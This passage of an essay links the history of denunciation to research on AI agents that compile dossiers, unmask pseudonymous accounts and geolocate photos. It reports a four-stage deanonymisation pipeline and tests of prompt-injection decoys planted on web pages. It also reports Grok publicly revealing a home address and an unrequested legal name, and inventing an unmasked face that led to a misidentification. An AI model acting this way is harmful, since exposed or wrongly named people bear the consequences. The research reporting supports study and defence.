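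Some people regarded secrecy as part of what denunciation meant. The historian Vladimir Kozlov wrote about the Soviet police archives of 1944 to 1953 in a chapter of Fitzpatrick and Gellately's *Denunciation in Modern European History, 1789-1989*. He quotes a Russian dictionary that defines denunciation as a "secret revelation" to government representatives. The Communists who denounced their comrades at public meetings didn't fit that definition.

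Penalties for false reports varied widely. The German army in the occupied Soviet Union imprisoned false accusers and had some of them whipped in front of their villages. The Chinese Communists condemned as traitors people who falsely accused others of treason. Under Stalin, a false denunciation carried little or no penalty, according to research by François-Xavier Nérard that Kalyvas cites. Kalyvas found very few cases of effective checking in civil wars, particularly where neither side had full control. Armies at war have few staff and little time to investigate accusations.

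Local people were sometimes better at judging accusations because they knew the quarrels behind them. A member of a rebel committee in a Greek village told Kalyvas about a young man who kept accusing his sweetheart's brother of speaking against the organisation. The committee member ignored the accusations because he knew the brother had interfered in the romance.

In June 1944 the Germans arrested several men in the small Greek town of Ermioni whom they suspected of belonging to the resistance. An assembly of 80 residents voted in secret on which of 15 local people to hand over, and was surprised to find that it had condemned more than half. A smaller committee then asked for advice in the neighbouring town of Kranidi, where the Germans had just shot six men whom the locals had handed over in a similar way. Ermioni let everyone go. When the rebels returned, the former prisoners asked them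 not to take revenge on the town, and the rebels agreed.

Nazi officials grew wary of denunciations that arose from marital disputes. In 1941 the Gestapo's Berlin headquarters told its offices to make anyone who denounced a spouse say under oath whether they had started or were considering divorce proceedings. The Minister of Justice added that even a denunciation that exposed a serious crime would not automatically win a divorce case. These rules made it harder to use the police to end a marriage, but people could still denounce their spouses.

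Denouncers also had to fear what their neighbours would think. In Greece, Kalyvas met several people who admitted taking part in violence, but nobody who openly admitted having denounced someone. In the West Bank, hospitals turned away the bodies of people killed as suspected informers for Israel, and the mother of one of them refused to claim his body. Denouncers can be disgraced in this way even when their report is truthful and they believe it was right to make it.

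### A wife on trial

Kalyvas assumes that people judge the danger of denouncing by who controls their village now, but acknowledges that they often fail to foresee how a war will develop. A denunciation that is safe today may become a crime under the next government.

In 1944 a German soldier home on leave made disparaging remarks about Hitler to his wife in private. She had turned to other men while he was away and wanted to be rid of him, so she reported him to the local Nazi party leader. A military court sentenced him to death, but the army sent him back to the front instead. After the war, prosecutors charged her with unlawfully depriving him of his liberty, an offence under the penal code of 1871. She argued that his remarks had been illegal at the time. In 1949 an appeals court in Bamberg still found her guilty. It noted that no law had obliged her to report him, and found that doing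 so for her own ends had offended the conscience and sense of justice of decent people.

The case became famous among legal philosophers, who call people like her "grudge informers". In 1958 H. L. A. Hart argued that if a country wants to punish them, it should openly pass a retroactive law, even though such laws are objectionable. Lon Fuller replied that the Nazis had corrupted the legal system so badly that it was doubtful whether their decrees deserved to count as law. Punishment in 1949 could have deterred her in 1944 only if she had expected Germany to lose the war and a later court to convict her.

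She knew her husband's opinions only because he trusted her enough to share them. People with this kind of knowledge, like the neighbours and relatives in the Gestapo files, usually had something to lose by using it, such as a friendship, a marriage or their good name. Fitzpatrick thinks denunciations within families were comparatively rare in the Soviet Union, largely because calling one relative an "enemy of the people" could send the whole family to the camps.

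Social friction held people back least when a relationship had already broken down. The soldier's wife wanted her marriage to end, and Bergemann's volunteers often denounced people they already disliked. These denouncers still knew enough about their targets to harm them, but had much less of a relationship to lose.

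## How cheaply can an AI agent investigate a named person?

A stranger with a grudge has no relationship to lose. But a stranger who has only a name must find the person's employer, address and the evidence against them, or pay a private investigator to do it, and few grudges are worth that expense. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026) that cost has always protected privacy online, because "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation".

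The researchers, from the university ETH Zurich and the research groups METR and Cedar Research, built an agent to find out whether this is still true. Given a name and enough detail to tell the person from others with the same name, the agent writes a dossier from sources that anyone can query online. Those sources go beyond what people chose to publish. Antipov (2026), in an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, mentions paid databases and services that search past data leaks. The agent had no access to closed government or company systems.

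All the targets were volunteers. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reports in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) that they gave informed consent, the study passed an ethics review, and the researchers kept the agent's implementation private.

### The contest with three investigators

The researchers hired three professional investigators, at an average of $72 an hour, to compete with the agent. Both had to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers, including questions about their relatives, love lives and where they lived. The investigators could use their normal tools, paid databases and AI services. Antipov reports that they spent about four hours on each person, got 55% of the answers right and cost an average of $284 per investigation. The agent reached the same score for $16, about an eighteenth of the price. When the average budget rose to $70, it got 78% right. It also answered 15 questions that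 none of the three investigators could.

The agent's first right answers cost much less than its later ones. With a budget of $16 a person, it spent $112 on the seven volunteers and got about 48 answers right, at roughly $2.30 each. The larger budget cost $378 more and produced about 20 more right answers, at nearly $19 for each additional one. The human investigators' right answers cost about $41 each, more than twice as much as the agent's additional ones.

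Seven people are a very small sample. With 88 questions, chance alone could move a score of 55% by about ten percentage points in either direction, and by more here because the questions cover so few people. One volunteer with an unusually sparse or extensive online record could shift the result noticeably. The exact ratio of 18 to 1 is therefore unreliable, but the agent would still be far cheaper if the true ratio were half as large.

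The conditions favoured the agent because the investigators couldn't interview witnesses, visit places or use certain offline sources, as they normally would. On the other hand, they were allowed to use AI, which may account for some of their speed. An investigator working ten years ago might have needed longer than four hours to reach 55%. The $16 is a running cost and presumably leaves out the months of skilled work needed to build such an agent.

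### What volunteers found in their own dossiers

In a larger part of the study, the agent wrote open-ended dossiers on about 140 volunteers instead of answering set questions. On average, a dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full and completed a questionnaire rated the dossiers' accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average.

Paleka and colleagues describe some of what the agent found. It worked out the dates of one participant's relationships and noticed that two overlapped. The participant confirmed this and wrote that it "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden". Another participant's dossier contained a home address that the participant believed was nowhere on the internet. The agent identified a third participant's father, a colonel, although neither of them had ever written publicly about the connection. It also found that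 a fourth participant's father had disappeared from the family home years earlier, which most of the participant's friends didn't know. It linked some volunteers to their anonymous accounts as well.

About 80% of the 89 participants found at least one fact in the dossier that they thought would be very hard to discover, and the median number of surprising finds was 11. 27% rated the potential harm as high if the dossier got out. The median estimate of how long a person would need to produce something comparable was 30 hours, and 12% of participants doubted that even a specialist could do it. These are guesses by people who mostly don't investigate others for a living. The contest's bill of $284 is much firmer evidence of what human work costs.

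The affair is the most significant of these finds, because the people who reported secret relationships to the Gestapo were mostly close to the target. The agent found the affair without any connection to the people involved, using traces that they or those around them had left online. Paleka and colleagues write that it finds evidence of affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses only "occasionally", so a stranger couldn't count on finding something like this about a particular target.

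About 97% of participants found at least one error in their dossier. In a closer check of the dossiers on 20 volunteers, about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% could not be settled. Nearly every dossier can contain an error even when few claims are false, because the dossiers are so long. If one made 300 claims, an error rate of 3% would mean nine false ones, and a reader who knew the facts would almost certainly spot at least one.

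Some of the mistakes were harmless. In one dossier, the agent identified a family cat's Facebook page as the profile of the participant's sister. In another, it wrongly accused the participant of exaggerating their achievements, an accusation the participant said could destroy a career. According to 爱范儿, evaluators judged that 13% of the false statements could do serious harm. That would be about one of the nine false claims in the imaginary dossier. A buyer who has never met the target can't tell which one it is, and the accurate pages around it make it more believable.

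The participants may not be typical. People with a lot to hide probably didn't volunteer, which would make the dossiers less damaging than the general public's. More than a third of the volunteers never completed the questionnaire, and those who did may have had more interesting dossiers, which would bias the results in the opposite direction. Nobody knows which bias is stronger.

### A thinner profile for under $3

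Researchers at Zhejiang University and Chongqing University had already built a cheaper agent and published their results in May 2026. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, started with a person's full name and main affiliation, such as a university or employer. They sorted what an agent can expose into three tiers, according to how much reasoning it takes to find:

- Direct identifiable information is stated outright, such as an email address or a phone number.
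- Contextually inferred information is implied by a single source. A blogger who complains about a kind of turn that drivers make in Melbourne, for instance, has given away the city without naming it.
- Aggregated mosaic information appears in no single source and only emerges when someone combines several.

One volunteer's results illustrate the third tier. The agent combined posts about hobbies and restaurants, each harmless on its own, to infer the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed the facts and was deeply shocked. Participants in a survey of 60 people rated this kind of aggregation as more invasive than inference from a single source, but they disagreed widely about whether looking into someone's public information invades privacy at all.

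The main test used 30 first authors from a computer science conference, all of whom had consented. Human experts profiled the same people, and reviewers checked every fact by hand. The researchers ran their agent on several models and also tried ordinary assistants with no special tools.

| Who or what did the search | Facts per person | Share of facts that were right | Time per person | Requests refused |
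|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes | None |
| Agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes | 3% |
| Agent running on GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes | 30% |
| Agent running on GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes | 3% |
| GPT-4o as an assistant, with search and reasoning | 9 | 92% | 5 minutes | None |
| Meta AI as a research agent | 18 | Under 1% | 7 minutes | None |

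According to the paper's abstract, the agent is over 90% accurate, takes under ten minutes and costs less than $3. No single run in this test is shown to have met all three conditions. The $3 figure is for the Gemini version, which took about 21 minutes, slightly longer than the human experts. The agent found about 89 correct facts per person, compared with the experts' 15, but it also made about seven mistakes per person, while the experts made none.

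Eighteen minutes of a human expert's time would cost about $22 at the $72 an hour that Paleka and colleagues paid. On that assumption, the agent was about seven times cheaper per person and about 40 times cheaper per correct fact. The second figure overstates the agent's advantage, because many of its facts concerned professional achievements and online presence, which would be of little use to a denouncer. An employer's name matters much more, since it identifies someone who could receive a denunciation. The experts might also have found more if they had worked for an hour.

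The ordinary assistants in the table varied widely in 2025. The best found nine facts per person, nearly all correct. Meta AI produced twice as many claims, but hardly any were both true and about the right person. A user who wanted to expose somebody could have got an answer from either in a few minutes, with no obvious sign of which to trust. Every model in the table dates from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably find more information and get more of it right.

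Academics are easy targets because universities, publishers and conferences put so much about them online. To test whether the results would hold for other people, Chen and colleagues profiled a second group of 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations. The agent, running on GPT-4.1, found an average of 68 facts about each of them in about six minutes. The volunteers checked the facts themselves and confirmed 92%, compared with 79% for the same model on the academics. The volunteers may have been more lenient than the reviewers, or may have recognised true statements about themselves that an outsider couldn't have verified.

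*Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, a small project by Lin, Pi and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to do the same from a name alone. The team investigated only its own members and reported its findings without scores. It concluded that the main danger is gathering scattered public facts cheaply into one place, rather than discovering secrets. This result follows partly from the team's rules, which barred the system from inferring sensitive attributes. The overlapping relationships and the commute suggest that an agent without such a rule can uncover secrets too.

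### Attempts to stop or mislead the agents

Chen and colleagues tested two defences, and both failed almost completely. The first was a standing instruction to the underlying model to refuse tasks that invade privacy. It blocked none of the agent's operations except at one stage with GPT-4o, where it blocked about 7%. Even that figure may be too high, because the researchers counted garbled output as a success along with refusals. An investigation consists of many small jobs, such as summarising a page, and few of them look like an attempt to expose someone.

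The second defence was one that targets could use on their own web pages. The researchers added instructions for any AI system to ignore its task, or planted invented facts. This worked at most 0.23% of the time.

Paleka and colleagues tried a subtler version with one volunteer, as 爱范儿 describes. The acknowledgements of a paper thanked a girlfriend who didn't exist, a social media profile gave a false birth year and home town, and the dates of an internship were slightly off. The agent compared its sources and noted in the dossier that the person seemed to be deliberately leaving misleading information. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, making the agent spend 5% more of its budget on checking. A test on one volunteer can't settle whether decoys work, and someone who had planted false details consistently for years might have done better. Still, decoys only help if the accurate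 information is hard to find, and for most people it is easy to find.

Removing information helped more than disguising it. Chen and colleagues used the agent's reports to help several volunteers file erasure requests with the sites that had published the material. The sites took down the original pages, and later the copies. Removal takes time, and the person has to know what has been published. Three quarters of the volunteers found information published without their consent, and all of them said the sources were outside their control. The researchers also suggest that publishers strip hidden data from photographs and use initials where full names aren't needed, but they didn't test how much this would help.

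Commercial assistants sometimes refuse. Lin and colleagues found that Claude and ChatGPT's research mode often refused direct requests to profile a person, although a custom system could compile a profile. In tests by Chen and colleagues, three models refused at least 70% of requests when they had no web search. No assistant with ordinary web search refused any request, while Google's research agent refused all of them.

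After reading their dossiers, 42% of the participants in the study by Paleka and colleagues said that AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, 14% said they should usually help, and the rest were somewhere in between. It is hard to know what a wider survey would find. The participants had all agreed to let an AI agent investigate them, which suggests they were less worried than most people, but many had also just been unpleasantly surprised by their dossiers. The researchers want AI companies to treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as serious misuse and to test models for it before release, much as they test for hacking skills.

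### The price of investigating 1,000 people

A difference of $268 matters to someone investigating one person, but an obsessive former partner could always save the money by spending a few evenings searching. Someone with a list of 1,000 names doesn't have that option. The table multiplies the prices from the two studies. The human price for a full dossier is based on the volunteers' guess of 30 hours, and the human price for a short profile is based on the experts' 18 minutes at $72 an hour.

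| Task | 1,000 people, human | 1,000 people, agent |
|---|---|---|
| Short profile from a name and affiliation | $22,000 | Under $3,000 |
| 55% of intrusive questions answered | $284,000 | $16,000 |
| 78% of intrusive questions answered | No measured price | $70,000 |
| Full dossier | About $2.2 million | $100,000 |

Human investigators would also take far longer. One investigator spending four hours on each of 1,000 people would need 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Full dossiers at 30 hours each would take 15 years. Many copies of an agent can run at once, so a user who could pay for them all could finish the job in days.

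A government or a large company could already afford to spend $284,000 on a mass investigation. At $16,000, a small campaign group, a wealthy individual or an online crowd that pools donations could now afford one too. Even $3,000 would buy a list of jobs and affiliations for 1,000 people, although these short profiles would give an abuser less information about homes and families.

Checking the results costs extra. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 minutes to read one dossier and about 850 hours to read 1,000. At $72 an hour, reading alone would cost about $61,000, more than half of what it cost to have the agent write them. At the rate found in the study, about 970 of the dossiers would contain at least one error, and looking for the errors would take longer than reading. Checking would therefore reduce the savings shown in the table. Buyers could keep the full savings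 by skipping the checks, but the people named in the dossiers would then suffer for the mistakes.

### What remains expensive

An agent that searches the web can find only what someone has put there. A stranger could not have learned from an online search that Frau Hof's husband hid a pistol, or what he said about Hitler at home. People now write down many more of their opinions than they did in 1939, and an agent can collect those, but it can't collect what they say at dinner unless someone else records it. Court files and local records that exist only on paper are as hard to reach as ever.

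Interviewing witnesses also takes time, because an investigator has to find the right people, persuade them to talk and judge whether they are lying. The contest did not allow interviews, so nobody knows how many of the agent's unanswered questions a few conversations would have settled.

Watching a place costs the most. Paying an investigator $72 an hour to watch a house day and night for a week would cost about $12,000, and watching 1,000 houses, also for a week, would cost about $12 million. A neighbour across the street can watch for free. The agent may find the address, but it doesn't reduce the cost of hiring someone to watch the house.

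## Can AI name the person behind an anonymous account, a photo or a face?

An agent needs a name to start compiling a dossier. A stranger who is angry about an anonymous post, or about someone in a video, doesn't have one, and until recently could get it only through luck or hours of detective work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that work large language models can do, and concluded that practical obscurity no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms. Their evidence is strong for people who write freely about their careers, but much weaker for people who take care to hide their identity.

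### Putting names to 338 accounts

The main test used Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers needed accounts whose owners they could verify, so they chose 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn page. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles, personal web addresses and other details that would directly identify the owner. An agent then used the summary to search the web for the person.

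It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no name for 86 accounts. So 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The researchers think a human investigator could need hours for the same job. At the $72 an hour that investigators charged in the dossier contest, one hour would cost at least 12 times as much as a correct name did here.

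Results on Reddit, a large discussion site, depended on what people wrote about. The agent named 13 of 25 users who posted in academic forums, and got five wrong. Among 36 people who had asked for career advice, it named nine and got one wrong. Many in this group had discussed software jobs in general terms, so little distinguished them once the researchers had removed the obvious identifiers.

All these people were easier to find than a typical anonymous poster. They had revealed who they were, so they probably hadn't been careful about what else they wrote, and the summaries still mentioned their universities, interests and even colleagues. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall is therefore probably too high. They argue that the rate of wrong names should still carry over to real anonymous accounts, since a cautious system has no reason to guess more wildly about them. It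 may not, because every Hacker News user in the test had a LinkedIn page for the agent to find. Some anonymous posters have almost no presence online under their real names, and any name the agent gives for them will be wrong.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with identifying details removed. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and proposed names for 11 of them. After checking by hand, the researchers judged nine of the names correct, but they couldn't confirm any of them.

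Scientists are easy to recognise because they describe projects they have also published. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people in other jobs, and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up under repeated checks. They relied at least partly on a small model, so a stronger one might find more. Someone with years of posts also reveals more than someone who gave one interview. Still, 3.4% is probably a better guide than 67% to an ordinary person's risk in a single redacted conversation.

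### Finding a known person's secret account

Lermen and colleagues also ran the search in the opposite direction, starting with 987 people's LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. An employer, a colleague or a former partner who wonders what someone posts anonymously would also start with a known person and look for the account. They already know things about the person and may hold a grudge, and a hidden account could give them something to report.

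The system works in four stages:

- Extract: a language model reads a person's posts and reduces them to a short description of their work, places and interests.
- Search: software turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar people get similar numbers, and picks out the closest candidates.
- Reason: a model compares those candidates with the target in detail and chooses one or none.
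- Calibrate: each match gets a confidence score, and the user discards those below a chosen threshold.

The reasoning stage made the biggest difference when the researchers allowed hardly any mistakes. At 99% precision, searching alone found 4.4% of the accounts, while searching and reasoning together found 45.1%. An older statistical method, developed to match film ratings, found 0.1%. The paper's experiment on pool size gives 33.0% instead of 45.1% for the same 89,000 accounts, so the exact gain is uncertain, but adding reasoning found roughly eight to ten times as many accounts as searching alone.

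At 90% precision, reasoning only doubled the share, from 26% to 54%. The search stage often puts the right account on the shortlist without ranking it first, and its similarity scores don't reliably show which matches are correct. A model can then compare the details and separate a candidate who fits the target's career history from one who contradicts it.

The task gets harder as the number of accounts to choose from grows. The table shows how many people the system found at 90% precision.

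| Accounts in the pool | With reasoning | Search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 40% |
| 89,000 | 55% | 27% |
| 1 million (projected) | 45% | 12% |
| 100 million (projected) | 27% | None |

With reasoning, recall falls by about nine percentage points each time the pool grows tenfold. The last two rows are rough guesses, based on extending this trend far beyond the largest pool in the experiment.

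People who write more are also easier to identify. In a test that matched people's comments in one Reddit film forum with their comments in others, the system found 3% of those who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Opening a new account doesn't necessarily prevent a match. The researchers split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and matched the two parts for about a third of the users at 99% precision.

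### When most people have no account to find

In the Hacker News test, every person had an account in the pool. An employer who searches for 10,000 members of staff can't assume that, and will get extra false matches from people who have never used the site. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this, which in simplified notation is:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + *pw* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of people who have an account there. Of those people, the system matches a share *r* to the right account and a share *w* to a wrong one. It also wrongly matches a share *f* of the people who have no account.

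Suppose *r* is 50%, *w* is 2% and *f* is 1%. If all 10,000 employees have accounts, the system produces 5,000 correct matches and 200 wrong ones, a precision of 96%. If only 100 have accounts, it matches 50 of them correctly and two wrongly, and it also wrongly matches 99 people who have no account. Precision drops to 33%, even though all three rates are the same.

A user can reduce false matches by raising the confidence threshold. In the Reddit test, the researchers report that the system could still find about 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. In a search for a million people, 100 would have a match and the system would find nine of them. To reach 90% precision, it could make only about one mistake among the other 999,900. The test included about 5,000 people without a match, far too few to establish such a low error rate, so the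 claim that mass searches would remain reliable when real matches are rare is weak. This weakness matters less to someone who is searching for one colleague and has good reason to think the account exists.

### What posts give away without a name

The extract stage has the longest history. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer people's location, occupation and income from ordinary online comments. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), Du, Li and colleagues automated the whole process, from collecting someone's posts to writing a profile.

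Their system, AutoProfiler, inferred an average of 86 facts about each Reddit user. One user's complaint about the lack of room in a small sports car, for example, hinted at his height. The researchers judged nearly all of 1,000 sampled inferences correct, but they couldn't check them against independent facts because they didn't know who the users were. A test on 220 Twitter users is more informative because their public biographies provided facts to check against. Using GPT-4, the system got between 86% and 90% of its inferences right, even after the researchers had masked names, places and organisations in the tweets. A profile cost 59 cents and took about 30 seconds. The researchers estimate that a human would need an hour and cost 50 times as much.

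A profile built from inferred facts doesn't by itself name the person. Du and colleagues used such facts to narrow each of the ten Reddit users who seemed easiest to identify down to fewer than five LinkedIn profiles. For one user, location, occupation, education and gender left only one profile. They also found that users who revealed sensitive things, such as family troubles, tended to reveal less that could identify them. People with the most to lose may already be protecting themselves to some extent, which again suggests that tests on open, talkative users overstate the danger to this group.

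Posts can also reveal roughly where someone lives. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test of six models on a week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users. The best model's median error was 20 km. For 135 users, at least one model's guess was within a kilometre of home, but Anthropic attributed 23 of those results mostly to luck. Most of the other users in that group had named a street, a venue or a student residence.

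### Newer models and better disguises

In October 2026, Wen and Li published a larger test with more recent models. They created 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people so they would know the right answers. The five best set-ups each named 47% to 48% of the people and took between 41 seconds and about four minutes on average. Two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

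Without web access, three open-weight models still named 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. Everyone in the test had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and had a web page, so these figures are weak evidence about people with no public profile.

The models often suggested several names for one interview. For the six strongest set-ups, only 18% to 45% of the suggested names were right. When the researchers kept only the names that a model had marked as high confidence, the share rose to between 89% and 97%. Someone looking for easy targets can therefore discard the doubtful names, but someone determined to unmask one particular critic may have only doubtful names to choose from and could be tempted to believe one. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer, it named another specific person 82% of the time.

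Removing names from a text gives little protection. Wen and Li tested several ways of disguising 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the speaker. After software had masked the names of people, places and organisations, at least one model still identified the speaker in 85% of them. Ordinary phrases about a job, a project and a period of time were enough. Replacing true details with false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75% to 34%, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. It also makes the text untrue, which is a serious drawback for an interview or a testimony.

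Telling the models not to identify anyone cut accuracy to 22%. But in more than a third of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already come across it while searching. A user may also get a name without asking for one. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes linked anonymous records to real people during harmless tasks, and more often when asked to.

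### Where someone took a photograph

Phones can store coordinates in a photo file, and many people know to remove them, but general AI models can now estimate the location from the picture itself. Anthropic tested this in September 2026 on 6,000 photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr, without letting the models search the web. It compared the results with earlier ones from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street scene is.

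| Who guessed | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 24% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23% |
| GeoGuessr players, top 0.01% | 151 km | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 10% |
| Kimi K3, open-weight | 385 km | 17% |
| GeoGuessr players, Gold Division | 1,714 km | Not given |

Anthropic concluded that the best models were approaching superhuman ability, but the comparison is loose because the players had seen different images and could look around the scene. Postma and Ramalho (2026) checked the claim in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* for Bellingcat, a group that investigates news events from online photos and videos. They gave each model 52 photos that had never appeared on the internet. The best models placed more than half within 25 km of the true location, and several placed at least ten within 1 km, but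 none came close to finding the exact spot every time.

Whether models beat people depends on which people, and on how the test scores them:

- In Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), *Doxing via the Lens*, models placed about 12% of everyday photos from California within 564 metres, roughly twice the rate of 268 people without special experience.
- In *GeoAgent* (2026), the best model had a median error of 5 km, compared with 996 km for the human reference group.
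- In *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), human experts scored the equivalent of a 70 km error in competition rounds, while one of the stronger models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the equivalent of 838 km.

The last result partly reflects the scoring. Models got zero for an invalid answer, while the human score used the better of two players' guesses in each round. Georgia Tech researchers who worked with the reigning GeoGuessr champion found models almost as good as the best players, though worse at explaining their answers. On this evidence, current models easily beat ordinary people and come close to experts, but don't reliably beat them.

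A doxxer would probably have photos with fewer clues than a tourist's. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 525 ordinary outdoor pictures, leaving out famous landmarks and anything that directly revealed the place. The better model placed 26% within a kilometre, for about 17 cents a photo. Its median error was 9 km, but its average error was 521 km because a minority of guesses were very far off. Someone with a single photo can't easily tell whether the guess is one of those.

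Even a good estimate of where a photo was taken seldom gives an address. In a city with 5,000 residents per square kilometre, nearly 16,000 people live within a kilometre of any point. Luo and colleagues also found photos taken at private homes harder to locate than photos taken in public places. A location estimate helps most when the searcher already has a name and must choose between people who share it, or knows the town and wants the street.

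Small details such as signs often show exactly where a photo was taken, so changing them helps hide the location. Shi and colleagues built a tool that edits a few of these details to suggest a different place. It reduced the share of photos that the better model placed within a kilometre of the true location from 26% to 4%, and cost about six cents a picture. Few people are likely to edit a holiday photo this way before posting it, and the tool can't help with pictures that others have already posted.

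### Faces and camera glasses

General assistants mostly decline to name a stranger from a face, though they will describe the rest of the picture. Their makers chose this restriction; face-matching technology has existed for years. Face-search services such as PimEyes let the public upload a picture of a face and see web pages that contain similar faces and often a name. Clearview AI sells a comparable service to police forces.

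A face-search service could have helped the train passenger identify the stranger he overheard joking about Hitler, if he had photographed the man and the man's face appeared somewhere online. But the service compares appearances, so it can return a lookalike, or a page that names someone else in the same photo.

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed how easy it could be to identify a stranger by their face. They wore Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses, which look much like ordinary glasses, and used software they had written to find the names and personal details of people they met. In their video, they greet strangers as if they already knew them. They said they wanted to warn people and would not release the software. The video shows successful encounters, so it can't establish how often the system failed or named the wrong person.

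*Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline* (Buchodi, June 2026) reports that the Android app for the glasses contains three face-recognition models. When Buchodi fed a test photo directly into the system, it detected the face, converted it into numbers, compared these with a list on the phone and displayed "Person Recognized". Ordinary users couldn't switch the feature on, and Buchodi saw no sign that Meta was sending identities to the test account.

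Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, reported that WIRED had also examined the code and found that Meta called the feature NameTag internally. Meta said it was still only exploring the technology. Four days after both reports appeared, Miller (2026), in *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app*, reported that the code was gone.

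The system that Buchodi tested could recognise only people on the list stored on the phone. If that list held only the wearer's friends, the glasses would help someone who forgets names but would be little use for exposing strangers. A list of everyone with a public profile would be far more dangerous, even with the same recognition software. The students had needed nothing from Meta but its camera, so removing the code doesn't stop anyone from building what they built.

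## Have AI tools already been used to expose or report people?

The two Harvard students identified strangers to warn people that it was possible. Others have used AI to expose protesters, immigration officers and private individuals, often hoping that an employer, a government or the public would punish the people they exposed. Only a few of the published cases involve general assistants, and the largest campaigns seem to have relied on people rather than AI.

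### General assistants

The clearest cases involve Grok, an assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can ask Grok a question in a public post, and anyone can read the reply.

On November 29, 2025, Dave Portnoy, the founder of the media company Barstool Sports, posted a photo of his vandalised front lawn in Florida, with no address visible. A user who liked the mailbox asked Grok where it was, and Grok replied with what seemed to be Portnoy's exact home address. Wilkins, in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address*, compared the address with Google's street images and found what looked like the same yard. By X's count, more than 1.3 million people had seen the reply, which was still online when Wilkins wrote. Portnoy had posted the photo under his own name, which can be enough to find an address, so Grok may not have worked anything out from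 the photo itself.

In February 2026, Grok publicly gave the legal name and birth date of the adult performer Siri Dahl, although nobody had asked for them and she had worked to keep both private. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*, impersonators then set up accounts in her legal name, and people used the name to repost stolen content. The entry relies on a single news report and on Dahl's account of what followed.

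In the third case, users did want to expose someone. On January 7, 2026, an officer of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in Minneapolis. He wore a mask in witnesses' videos, so X users asked Grok to "unmask" him, and it apparently produced a realistic picture of a bare face. Hany Farid, an expert on digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, explained in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) that such tools tend to invent facial details, so the result can look sharp without resembling the real person.

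The picture spread along with a name, Steve Grove. By the next morning, people were directing their anger at two men with that name who had nothing to do with the shooting. One was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, which suspected a coordinated disinformation campaign. The other owned a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and woke up to find his Facebook page under attack. He told a local newspaper that he never went by Steve and didn't work for ICE. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) confirmed that the pictures were fake and that the officer was not Grove. Journalists soon identified the actual officer.

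Grok's only known contribution was the invented face, which made the accusation look as if it had evidence behind it. NPR couldn't establish where the wrong man's name came from. Someone may have noticed that the face resembled a real person, or may have made the name up.

### Face recognition and purpose-built tools

Activists had been trying to name masked ICE officers for months before the shooting. Dominick Skinner, an Irishman living in the Netherlands, founded a website called ICE List in June 2025 to publish the names of immigration enforcement staff. Ng's *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* reports Skinner's estimate that he and his volunteers had used AI to name at least 20 officers who wore masks during arrests. The AI tool estimates what the covered part of a face looks like, so it has the same weakness as Grok's picture. Skinner said about 60%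 of the results pointed to the wrong person, and that volunteers checked each one by other means before publishing a name.

At that rate, the volunteers would have had to reject about 30 other people to find 20 officers. Their checks are therefore the main protection for anyone who resembles a computer-generated guess. The figures come from Skinner himself, and ICE would not comment on whether the published names were correct.

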